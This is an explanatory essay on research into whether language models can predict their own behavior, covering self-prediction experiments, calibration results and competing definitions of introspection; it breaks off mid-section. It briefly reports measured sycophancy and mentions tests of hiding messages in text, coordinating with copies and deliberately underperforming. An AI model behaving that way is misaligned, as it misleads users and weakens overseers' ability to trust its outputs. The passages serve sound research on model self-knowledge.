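# Language Models Predicting Their Own Behavior, and the Kind of Self-Knowledge This Shows

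## What it means for a language model to predict its own behavior

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or finishing a sentence. Researchers can ask it a *hypothetical question* about what it would output if given a particular prompt. They then give it that prompt and compare its answer to the hypothetical question, called a *self-prediction*, with its actual output, called its *object-level behavior*.

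Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, study models' predictions of their own behavior because a model that could report facts about itself, beyond what anyone could infer from its training data, might also report on its knowledge or its goals. They concede that anyone who only wants to know what a model does with a prompt can run it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, have a more practical reason. Behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and tests of long tasks, with tools or with several parties, are expensive to build. A developer who cannot run a situation may want to ask the model what it would do, and to know how far to trust the answer.

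### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In Anthropic's Claude models, a token averages about 3.5 English characters (Anthropic, *Glossary*). A model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*).

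A *forward pass* is one run of the network over its input. The tokens enter as lists of numbers, and a stack of layers transforms them to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the input and starts the next pass. An answer of ten tokens therefore takes ten passes, and each pass can draw on all the earlier tokens.

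*Temperature* is the setting that fixes how random the pick is. Write z_i for the score of token i and τ for the temperature. The probability of token i is then

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At temperature 1 the higher-scoring token has a probability of 73%. At 0.5 it has 88%, and at 2 only 62%. At temperature 0 the formula breaks down (it would divide by zero), and the program takes the likeliest token every time. That is the theory, anyway: Anthropic warns its users that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at 0.

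Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that the user sets the temperature and the model has no direct access to the value. Temperature matters for self-prediction because it affects how much the model's answers vary. At temperature 0 the model almost always gives the same answer, but at temperature 1 its answers vary, so no single forecast can be right every time. Binder and colleagues imagine a model that names an animal and outputs "cat" in 60% of runs, "bear" in 30% and "bat" in 10%. The second character of its answer is "a" in 70% of runs, so a perfectly calibrated model would forecast "a" 70% of the time.

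*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, which shifts its outputs toward the patterns in those examples. Researchers use it to give a model practice at hypothetical questions, and also to change the model's behavior and test whether its predictions about itself change to match. *Chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Every token the model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can use earlier steps in later ones and may reach a result over several hundred passes that it couldn't reach in one.

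### One item, from prompt to score

In one item from Binder and colleagues, the prompt is "Complete the next number: 1, 4, 6", and the model outputs 2. In a separate conversation, the experimenters ask the model whether its response would be an even or an odd number if it received the same prompt. The model outputs "even", which counts as a correct prediction because 2 is even.

The experimenters compare the forecast with the model's own output, not with the right answer to the puzzle, so it does not matter that 2 is a rather strange continuation of 1, 4, 6. If the model had output 9, the forecast "even" would have been wrong, however good 9 might be as a continuation. The experimenters also look for prompts on which models differ. Nearly any capable model can work out that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6, so we could learn nothing about a particular model from its correct forecast there.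 Open-ended number sequences, unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, and choices between raising prices and leaving them alone give models more room to differ.

The experimenters ask whether the model's output would be even or odd, rather than which number it would be, because a model could name the number while ignoring the hypothetical part of the question. Asked "What would your output be given this prompt?", it could skip everything before the prompt, solve the number puzzle in the ordinary way and output 2. Its answer would be correct, but it would not have answered a question about itself. When the experimenters ask for a property of the output, the model has to take a further step from 2 to "even". Their other properties work in the same way. One is the second character of a sentence completion. If the model completes "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct forecast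 is "i". Another is whether the model's choice in a business dilemma favors wealth.

The two questions go into separate conversations because a model's input includes everything in the conversation so far. If the direct answer came first, the model could classify the 2 already in its input instead of forecasting. If the forecast came first, the word "even" would be in the input when the number puzzle arrived, and could bias the answer toward an even number. Comșa and Shanahan told one of Google's Gemini models that it had a temperature setting and asked whether the setting was high or low. The model replied, correctly, that it was probably low, since its recent responses had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan accept this as a minimal example of introspection, but the model based its reply on the transcript, and anybody reading the same transcript could have drawn the same inference.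 Separate conversations prevent a model from using its earlier answer in this way.

Experimenters usually forbid chain of thought during the forecast, for much the same reason. Otherwise the model could solve the puzzle in writing, get 2 and note that 2 is even, and the forecast would again come from text already in the context. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) forbid it in *Me, Myself, and π* so that the model cannot simulate itself in writing. Binder and colleagues give a weaker reason. They suspect that basic introspective abilities do not depend on chain of thought, and they leave forecasts that use it to later work.

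It is hard to stop a model from reasoning in writing before it answers. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, switched off the thinking modes of widely used models and checked for reasoning in the text before the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across five models, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to such questions from near zero to roughly 40%, and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Visible reasoning was rarest on yes-or-no questions, so it should be less of a problem for even-or-odd questions, but experimenters still have to inspect the responses and discard any that contain working. A bare answer rules out only written reasoning. The network still computes within its forward passes, and most of the dispute over self-prediction is about what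 it computes there.

A model's raw accuracy at predicting its own behavior means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be. Suppose a model outputs an even number for 80 out of 100 number sequences. Someone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without seeing the sequences. Binder and colleagues therefore compare each score with the frequency of the most common answer to that type of question, and they count a model that does no better as having failed. In this example, 80% is a failure and 85% is a modest success. For the second character of a word, where the most common letter might appear in only 20% of answers, 40% would be respectable. So raw accuracies for different properties are not comparable, and an average over many properties can hide the ones that a model cannot predict at all.

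Beating this baseline shows that a model's forecasts change with the prompt in roughly the right way. It does not show that the model has special knowledge of itself, since a second model trained on the same record of answers might do equally well. Binder and colleagues tested this possibility in their main experiment.

### Four things a model may forecast

In the number sequence task, the model predicts a *single answer*. The answer is short, and at temperature 0 the prompt and the network fully determine it, so the model might compute it in the same forward pass that produces the prediction. In other studies, models predict quite different things, and a model that succeeds at one kind of prediction may well fail at another.

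Blandfort and Pawar ask a model to predict its own *behavioral rate*, which is how often it acts in a given way across many prompts of one type. One of their tests concerns sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user. The model answers an exam question correctly, the user pushes back, and the experimenters count how often the model drops the correct answer in each exam subject. They score the model's estimates of these rates by the average size of the error and by the correlation between estimated and measured rates across subjects, which shows whether the model can identify the subjects where it gives way most.

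Forecasts can score well on error but poorly on correlation. If a model gives way 5% of the time in most subjects and forecasts 0% for all of them, its errors are small, but its forecasts contain no information about where it is weakest. Llama-3.3-70B did forecast 0% for every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar give constant forecasts like this a correlation score of zero. To predict a rate rather than a single answer, a model would have to work out a great many responses or draw on some general picture of how it, or assistants like it, behave.

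In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ask about the effect of a change in the prompt. One case involves Gemma-3-27B and animation code containing a function that produces random numbers. The model misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The correct forecast for whether renaming the parameters would change the model's description of the range is therefore "yes". The researchers label the answer "yes" if an edit changes the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points (here it changed by 83) and "no" if it changes the rate by at most 15.

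This kind of forecast concerns the difference between two rates. A model could predict exactly what it tends to do and still be unable to identify which words in the prompt make it do so. Karvonen and colleagues also depart from the rule of separate conversations by asking the question as a follow-up to the model's original answer. This does little harm, because the conversation includes the original answer but not the outcome of the edited prompt, which is what the model has to forecast.

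Naphade and colleagues test whether a model can predict the conclusion of reasoning it has not yet done. They present an ethical dilemma with two courses of action, have the model reason in writing ten times, and average the probabilities it reaches. Then they ask the model to predict, without writing out any reasoning, which action it would eventually choose. Beating the most-common-answer baseline is not enough here, because a model whose reasoning usually ends at its quick answer could forecast well just by giving that answer. So the researchers also collect the quick answer by posing the dilemma with no reasoning allowed and no mention of a forecast. They then check whether the forecast is closer than the quick answer to the reasoned result, since only that improvement can count as foresight.

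A language model that has not yet reasoned through a dilemma is in something like the position of a person who has not made up their mind, and such people seem to have trouble predicting what they will choose. Someone weighing a job abroad, when asked whether they will go, seldom estimates the odds from how often they have moved before. They go back to thinking about the salary and their family, because they are still deciding, and treating the choice as a fact to be discovered seems to be a way of no longer making it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can deliberate about a choice and predict it at the same time. A language model will predict its own choice whenever someone asks. Is it then treating the choice as a fact about a system, as an outside observer would, or is it making the choice early and reporting the result?

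## Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

In October 2024 Binder and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own answers better than another model trained on the same record of those answers. Their study appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 and shaped most of the later debate. The models they used (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B) are now several generations old, so the failures may be specific to them, although the successes still show what is possible.

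### An earlier test without an observer

Rudolf Laine and colleagues had asked models for self-predictions a few months earlier in the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well" at predicting their own outputs. But every model scored only marginally above chance on a task where two decision rules fitted a scenario equally well and the model had to predict which one it would follow.

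A moderately good score is hard to interpret without an observer's score to compare it with. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 when they studied whether a model can predict that it will answer a factual question correctly. They compared models trained on their own records with models trained on another model's. Binder and colleagues describe the results of that comparison as mixed but generally positive, and they made the same comparison their main experiment.

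### What the comparison is meant to show

Binder and colleagues define introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that "cannot be derived (logically or inductively)" from its training data alone. Taken literally, the definition may be impossible to satisfy, because someone with the training data, the network's random starting values and enough computing power could rebuild the model and watch what it does. So they test a similar criterion, under which a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports it correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

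GPT-4o's knowledge that it is GPT-4o, made by OpenAI, would fail this test, because the training data or the prompt probably includes it. A model's knowledge that it is bad at three-digit multiplication is less clear-cut. If the training data contained a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from the same data. If the data contained no such feedback, the knowledge might be introspective.

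If M1 and M2 learn from the same examples of M1's behavior and M1 still predicts itself better on new prompts, the extra accuracy must come from something other than the examples. Binder and colleagues call this *privileged access*, meaning that M1 has a way of learning about itself that gives it an advantage over any outside observer with the same evidence. M1 could also do better simply because it is the better forecaster, so they also swap the roles. If GPT-4o were just better at this kind of task than Llama, it would beat Llama at predicting both models.

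The experiment departs from the definition in two ways. First, M2 gets only examples of M1's behavior, not M1's full training data, and Binder and colleagues assume the examples are roughly as useful. Second, they concede that M2's failure to predict a fact does not prove that nobody could derive it. A more capable M2 might succeed, so the experiment measures M1's advantage only over the particular M2 they chose.

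*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* objects instead that the definition is too weak, because it does not exclude a model that reads its own outputs and infers something anyone else could infer from them. The paper reserves "introspection" for access to internal states, and prefers "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about what a model would do. This dispute is partly about terminology, and the comparison between M1 and M2 is informative whichever term one uses.

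### How the experiment works

Suppose the model to be predicted is Llama 70B. The procedure has four steps.

1. The experimenters put prompts to Llama at temperature 0, record its outputs, and extract a property from each one, such as its second character.
2. They fine-tune Llama on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own behavior, each paired with the correct answer. This produces M1.
3. The fine-tuning also shifts Llama's ordinary outputs slightly. They therefore take the behavior of M1, not of the original Llama, and fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples. This produces M2, which practices *cross-prediction*, the forecasting of another model's behavior.
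4. They ask M1 and M2 for forecasts about M1 on tasks that neither met in training, and compare both sets of forecasts with M1's actual outputs.

Step 3 should favor M2 slightly, because M2 trains on the very behavior that it will later have to predict.

The training prompts come from six datasets: unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of countries, sequences of colors, dilemmas about wealth, dilemmas about power, and science questions from the ARC test. Six other datasets are held out for testing: unfinished stories, sequences of animals, sequences of English words, dilemmas about short-term gain, dilemmas about self-preservation, and exam questions from the MMLU collection. Binder and colleagues explain in the preprint that the properties to be predicted stay the same, so a model that practiced predicting the second character of its response to a Wikipedia sentence now has to predict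 the second character of its response to a sequence of animals. A good score on the held-out tasks rules out memorized answers, but it doesn't show that the model could handle a new kind of question about itself.

The scoring of refusals also matters, because Binder and colleagues count a refused forecast as wrong. Models without this fine-tuning refuse about half of the hypothetical questions, often with the remark that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. After training, the models answer nearly all of them.

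### The advantage in accuracy

GPT-4o's average accuracy at self-prediction on the held-out tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4% with training. Llama's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5's from 16.3% to 37.3%. Some of this improvement probably consists of learning to answer at all, given how many questions the untrained models refused. The averages also cover very different results for different properties, as these accuracies (in percent) show:

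| Property of the output | GPT-4o, before training | GPT-4o, after | Llama 70B, before training | Llama 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 41.5 | 63.2 | 28.4 | 67.3 |
| Third word | 7.4 | 8.8 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Second character | 19.0 | 49.8 | 19.1 | 47.6 |
| Even or odd | 40.4 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 63.2 |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3 | 74.4 | 51.2 | 64.0 |
| Fits a described ethical stance | 78.0 | 86.8 | 60.4 | 72.7 |
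| Is one of the listed options | 77.5 | 92.3 | 84.6 | 89.3 |

Both models can barely predict the third word, and accuracy is already low for the second, which GPT-4o predicts correctly about 15% of the time. A model writes its first word in its first forward pass or two. To predict its second word, it would have to continue the computation past text it has not yet written.

The cross-trained models did much worse. GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability cannot explain both gaps.

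GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points, which is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but too small to mean much. On fresh prompts from the training tasks, it had no advantage. Binder and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 was too weak to work out both an answer and a property of that answer without writing anything down.

They then looked for less interesting reasons why M2 might lose.

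M2's accuracy leveled off as it was given more examples of the other model's behavior, which suggests that adding more of the same kind would not have helped much. GPT-4o predicted Llama with 30.8% accuracy with 1,000 examples, 35.2% with 10,000, and 35.1% with 30,000. (This is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison of the same two models, but Llama is still about 13 points ahead at predicting itself.) GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 leveled off at 36.2%, against 49.6% for GPT-4 itself. A different kind of evidence about Llama might have helped. Blandfort and Pawar still regard an imitator trained on a finite set of examples as a weaker control than their own comparison with the behavior of other models.

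The training questions addressed M2 as "you" even though the answers described another model, which could have lowered its accuracy. But replacing "you" with "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting GPT-4 from 34.9% to 35.7%, so the wording hardly mattered.

Before self-prediction training, the models predicted their own behavior poorly, and only GPT-4o scored slightly above the baseline of always guessing the most common answer. M1 might have learned facts about itself in its original training, but it could make little use of them, or of anything else it draws on, without this further training.

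### Forecasting how often, without having seen how often

The training examples contain only a model's answer at temperature 0. For the imagined model that names a cat, a bear or a bat, a calibrated forecast of the second character is "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. At temperature 0 this model always outputs "cat", so the training example has "a" as its answer and doesn't show that "e" has a 30% chance. If M1 still forecasts "e" in about 30% of runs, that figure must come from somewhere other than the example.

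To check this, Binder and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from held-out tasks and sampled 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. They did so both for the ordinary prompts and for the hypothetical questions. They sorted the properties into bins according to how probable each one was in the actual outputs, and then computed the *mean absolute deviation*,

MAD = (1/B) Σ_b |o_b − h_b|

where B is the number of bins, o_b is the average actual probability in bin b, and h_b is the average probability in the forecasts. If properties that really occur 70% of the time get forecasts averaging 60%, their bin contributes an error of 10 points. Lower scores are better. In the following table, the cross-trained model is Llama where the target is GPT-4o, and GPT-4o where the target is Llama.

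| Target and property | Untrained model's error | Cross-trained model's error | Self-trained model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, listed options | 26.6 | 18.0 | 11.9 |
| Llama 70B, first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
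| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B, listed options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

Self-training gives the lowest error in seven of the eight rows. The exception is Llama's ethical stance, where self-training barely changed the error and the cross-trained GPT-4o had a lower one.

I find these results harder to explain away than the accuracy scores, because neither M1 nor M2 had the information, and only M1 made up for the lack of it.

 

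Binder and colleagues also stress that the self-trained models are well calibrated for their second and third most likely behaviors, with errors of about 3 to 5 points. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the second most likely behavior can never have a probability above 50%, nor the third above 33%, which leaves less room for error. For the most likely behavior, GPT-4o's forecasts of the second character were off by 22 points and Llama's by 12.

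### Changing the model to see whether its forecasts follow

A model could do well in all these tests by learning a fixed description of itself during self-prediction training. If so, its predictions should go out of date when its behavior changes. Suppose a model used to continue a certain list of countries with "Somalia" and now continues it with "China". It will predict "o" as the second character if it relies on the old description, and "h" if it draws on whatever now produces its answers.

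Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples contained no hypothetical questions. The new training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On held-out prompts where the answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. For GPT-4, the figures were 33.6% and 12.2%.

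The result is easier to interpret for yes-or-no properties, because when the answer to a prompt has flipped, a forecast must match either the old answer or the new one. Random guessing would match the new one half the time. GPT-4o's forecasts matched its new ethical stance in 76% of cases and its new choice among listed options in 66.4%. Llama's forecasts matched its new ethical stance in 61.3% of cases but its new choice among listed options in only 30.4%, so on listed options it mostly still forecast its old answers.

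This experiment is important because nobody told the changed model anything about its new behavior. A stored description cannot account for most of GPT-4o's results, although it might account for Llama's on listed options. The experiment is indirect evidence of privileged access, because it assumes that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to shift its behavior in the same way on new prompts. Models also began to get worse at predicting themselves when they were trained on more than 1,000 examples of the new behavior. Early tests suggested that mixing some self-prediction examples into the second round of training reduces this decline.

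### Two other explanations

M1's behavior might follow a simple rule, such as repeating the last item in a sequence, and M1 might predict itself by learning that rule during training. Binder and colleagues reply that a more capable M2 would learn the rule from the same examples and predict M1 equally well. This reply is convincing for rules that are equally simple for every model, but less so for patterns that are easy for Llama to learn and not for GPT-4o. It also doesn't answer the objection that M1 predicts itself better only because no other model is as similar to M1 as M1 itself.

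Another possibility is that self-prediction training makes a model's behavior more uniform, and so easier to predict. To test this, Binder and colleagues resampled the test prompts so that the answers were about equally varied (had similar *entropy*) before and after training. In the changed-behavior experiment with GPT-4o, the forecasts then matched the new behavior 36.3% of the time and the old behavior 21.3%, almost the same as before the resampling. This explanation is also doubtful for the main experiment, because M2 predicts the same M1, and a more uniform M1 would be easier for M2 to predict too.

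### Where the advantage disappears

Models did badly when the property depended on a long output. They could not reliably predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of an answer, or whether a film review would be positive. Most did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues speculate that a self-predicting model simulates its answer and then extracts the property from it, and that a whole story is too much to simulate in one forward pass.

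The most important result for practical use is about whether a model changes its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" In the preprint, Binder and colleagues report that they trained both Llama and GPT-4o to predict when Llama would do this. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, against a baseline of 50%. So the behavior is predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it over another model that had studied Llama's record.

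The published version omits this comparison and includes a different test. GPT-4o was trained to predict only ordinary properties of its answers, such as words and letters, and then had to forecast whether it would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", whether a user's stated opinion would sway it, and whether its answers would be correct. The training did not significantly improve its forecasts on any of the three. The omitted comparison showed that models can learn to forecast when they will give way if they are trained on that directly, though no better than another model can.

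Self-prediction training seems to have taught the models a narrow skill, because it did not improve their results on most other tests of self-knowledge. On the Situational Awareness Dataset as a whole, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before the training and 0.48 after it. A control model, which had practiced similar tasks without predicting itself, scored 0.49. The one clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was on Predict Tokens, a task that closely resembles the training. Binder and colleagues also found no clear gains in coordinating with copies of the same model, hiding messages in text, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

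### From the preprint to the published paper

The two versions report the same main experiments and numbers but make different claims. In the preprint's abstract, Binder and colleagues describe introspection as acquiring knowledge that "originates from internal states". They suggest that we could simply ask a model about its beliefs, world models and goals instead of painstakingly analyzing its workings. They also speculate that an introspective model might report whether it has feelings or desires, which could tell us something about its moral status.

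In the published abstract, Binder and colleagues no longer mention feelings, desires or moral status, and they moved the discussion of moral status to an appendix. They now claim evidence for privileged access instead of introspection, and explain that by "introspection" they mean only privileged access to one's own behavior. They also now concede that M2's failure proves nothing about derivability. But they kept the claim in the title that language models can learn about themselves "by introspection".

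The narrower claim fits the experiments better. None of them tested reports about feelings, beliefs or goals. The moral-status proposal depends on skill at predicting letters and multiple-choice answers extending to such reports, but that skill did not extend to predicting responses to "Are you sure?" Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that the results are compatible with privileged access, but argue that introspection in a strong sense also requires the model to represent something about its own representations, for example that it had produced an answer by guessing. A model that internally runs the prompt and reads off the second letter does not need to do this.

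### The same comparison with other kinds of self-knowledge

Later studies have compared models with other models on different tasks, and their results conflict. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what happens inside a network, including how its output changes when an experimenter alters its internal activity or removes part of the input. Models explained their own computations more accurately than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable. This extends the advantage beyond the short answers Binder and colleagues studied.

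Naphade and colleagues compared models without any fine-tuning and found that, on average, a model estimates its own distribution of answers better than other models estimate it (p = 0.021). Qwen3-235B was considerably worse at estimating itself than the other models were at estimating themselves, but it still estimated its own distribution better than they estimated it. The other models had not been trained on the answers of the model they were estimating, so the finding shows that a model has some information about itself that models without this training lack. Outpredicting a model trained on thousands of its answers would be a stronger result.

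*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behavior. A Llama model and a Qwen model each had to explain its own behavior and the other's, and success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general capability as on whose behavior it was explaining.

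## Whether the advantage shows privileged access or only similarity

A model may predict its own behavior best because it has privileged access, or only because no other model behaves so much like it. To tell which, we need better controls and some agreement on what introspection is, which researchers have defined in at least five ways.

### The definitions, tried on the same cases

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and that state or mechanism helped cause the report. They leave out the traditional requirements that introspection be direct and that it give a person better access to their own mind than anyone else has. Some philosophers and psychologists reject these requirements for humans too, and think we learn about our own minds much as we learn about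 other people's.

Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two kinds of conversation with Google's Gemini. In one, Gemini writes a short poem about elephants and then describes a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. The most likely explanation is that it was imitating how human writers talk about their work, so the report does not meet the definition.

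In one of Comșa and Shanahan's examples, Gemini writes a sentence about elephants and uses it to judge whether its own sampling temperature is high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it writes that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answers "low". At 1.5, it writes about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answers "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection because the temperature affects the style of the sentence, and the style leads to the answer. They did not measure how often such answers are right, and they note that some are wrong.

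Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature, shows him the thermometer when he wakes, and asks whether he has a fever. His answer is accurate and his bodily state caused it, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. They propose that introspection is a process that gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes. They require this advantage for a practical reason, which is that we may as well ask an outsider if a model's self-reports are no better than the outsider's.

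Under this stricter definition, a model's forecasts of its own short answers may not count as introspection, because an outsider can run the prompt and read the output. Doing so takes about as much computation as asking the model for a forecast, and it is far more accurate. Song, Lederman and colleagues let the outsider prompt the model when they discuss temperature. If they also allow this here, such forecasts cannot count, yet they cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, accepts that such forecasts don't count. Li gives the outside model equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs, so that a model cannot qualify merely by simulating itself. The observer in Binder and colleagues' experiment is weaker, because it has a record of past answers and cannot run the model on the new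 prompt.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets four conditions for a model's report about its own state to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must run inside the network, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state. A model could fail this last condition if an experimenter stimulated the network so that it tended to output "love". It may begin a sentence with "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having registered anything about itself.

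Lindsey tests this by altering a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In one example, the experimenter records the activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracts those for a control prompt, and adds the difference to the model's activations during another conversation. The experimenter tells the model that someone may have injected a thought and asks whether it detects one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

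Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and *second-order computation*, their term for representing one's own representations. The table applies each definition to the same four cases. Few of the researchers discuss all four, so some of the verdicts are inferred from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Account of writing the poem | Temperature judged from own sentence | Trained forecast of a short answer | Detecting an injected concept |
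|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | No | Yes, if accurate | Yes, if a disposition is an internal state | Yes |
| Binder and colleagues | No | Only if the observer cannot see the sentence | Yes | Yes |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | No | No | No, if the observer may run the model | Probably |
| Lindsey | No | No | No, this is self-modeling | Yes, though evidence for the fourth condition is indirect |
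| Singh and colleagues | No | No | No, it meets only the first condition | Not established |

Someone can accept every number that Binder and colleagues report and still deny that their models introspect. Whether a model has "privileged access" may also depend on the observer, because the model may have an advantage over someone who studies records of its behavior but not over someone who can run it.

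### What models know about their temperature

Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the temperature test on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked each model for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game World of Warcraft), and either specified that it should be factual or "crazy" or left the type open. Each model then judged its own temperature.

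Every model nearly always answered "high" after being instructed to write a crazy sentence and "low" after being instructed to write a factual one, whatever the real setting. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have been judging how creative the sentence was, which the experimenters could control through the prompt.

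A second experiment used only the sentences written at temperatures of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, and all four models judged the temperature used for each one. A model that had just written a sentence was no more accurate than a different model that saw the prompt and the sentence.

However, neither did better than chance. This makes the second experiment weaker evidence than it looks, because a tie at chance level is little evidence of which has better access. It also means that these models' reports were too inaccurate to meet even the lightweight definition.

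Temperature is hard for any model to infer because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores. In principle, a model could infer a high temperature from frequent sampling of tokens to which it gave low scores, evidence that an outsider lacks. Nothing in the results suggests that these models use this evidence.

### The similarity objection

The objection to the main experiment has two premises and a conclusion:

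1. The more alike two models are, the better one predicts the other.
2. No model is as much like Llama as Llama itself.
3. So Llama should predict Llama better than GPT-4o does, whether or not Llama has any way of looking inward.

The first premise is plausible and the second is trivially true. If both hold, we should expect a self-prediction advantage whether or not the model introspects, so we can't tell from the advantage alone whether privileged access or similarity explains it.

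Similarity alone can produce this advantage even in simple statistical models. If we split a data set randomly into two halves and fit a linear regression and a logistic regression to each, the two linear regressions may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic regression. Each linear regression would then be the best available predictor of the other, but this would not be evidence of introspection.

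If the advantage reflects only similarity, there is a simple account of how language models predict their own behavior. Suppose a model is asked what the third letter of its response would be if it had to continue "Laos, Peru, Fiji". Self-prediction training may teach it to ignore the hypothetical and simply find the third letter of the next country. Llama and GPT-4o would each use the country it was most likely to give, so each would predict its own response correctly without reasoning about its own behavior.

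Similarity alone could explain two findings offered as evidence of privileged access. First, more examples of the other model's answers eventually stopped helping GPT-4o predict that model. This only shows that the examples did not make GPT-4o similar enough to it. Second, when further training changed a model's behavior, its forecasts followed the change. Similarity predicts this too, because the changed model is still most like itself.

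Models do not always predict themselves better than other models do. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's, and found no such advantage. Each model is more similar to itself than to the other, so similarity alone does not guarantee an advantage. It presumably helps only when a model uses the same mechanisms to predict its answer as to produce it.

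The objection also applies to studies that compare models from different families, such as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). This paper reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than explanations from other families' models do, even when those models are stronger. General ability therefore can't explain the advantage, but similarity still could, because a model from another family differs from the target in its data, its design and much else. To separate similarity from privileged access, researchers need an observer that is almost identical to the target.

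### Comparing a model with its near-twins

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) made this comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some were *seed variants*, which differ only in the random values they started training with. None had been trained to predict its own behavior.

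They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways, using pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences, S₁ and S₂:

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

For the other measure, the model has to choose the better sentence by answering "1" or "2". Models may favor whichever option comes first, so the experimenters put the question both ways round. With S₁ first in prompt p₁ and second in prompt p₂,

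Δ_meta = ½ [ (log P("1" | p₁) − log P("2" | p₁)) + (log P("2" | p₂) − log P("1" | p₂)) ]

A positive value on either measure means the model favors S₁. The experimenters then correlated model A's Δ_meta with model B's Δ_direct across all sentence pairs, for every combination of A and B. If A has privileged access, its stated judgments should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model.

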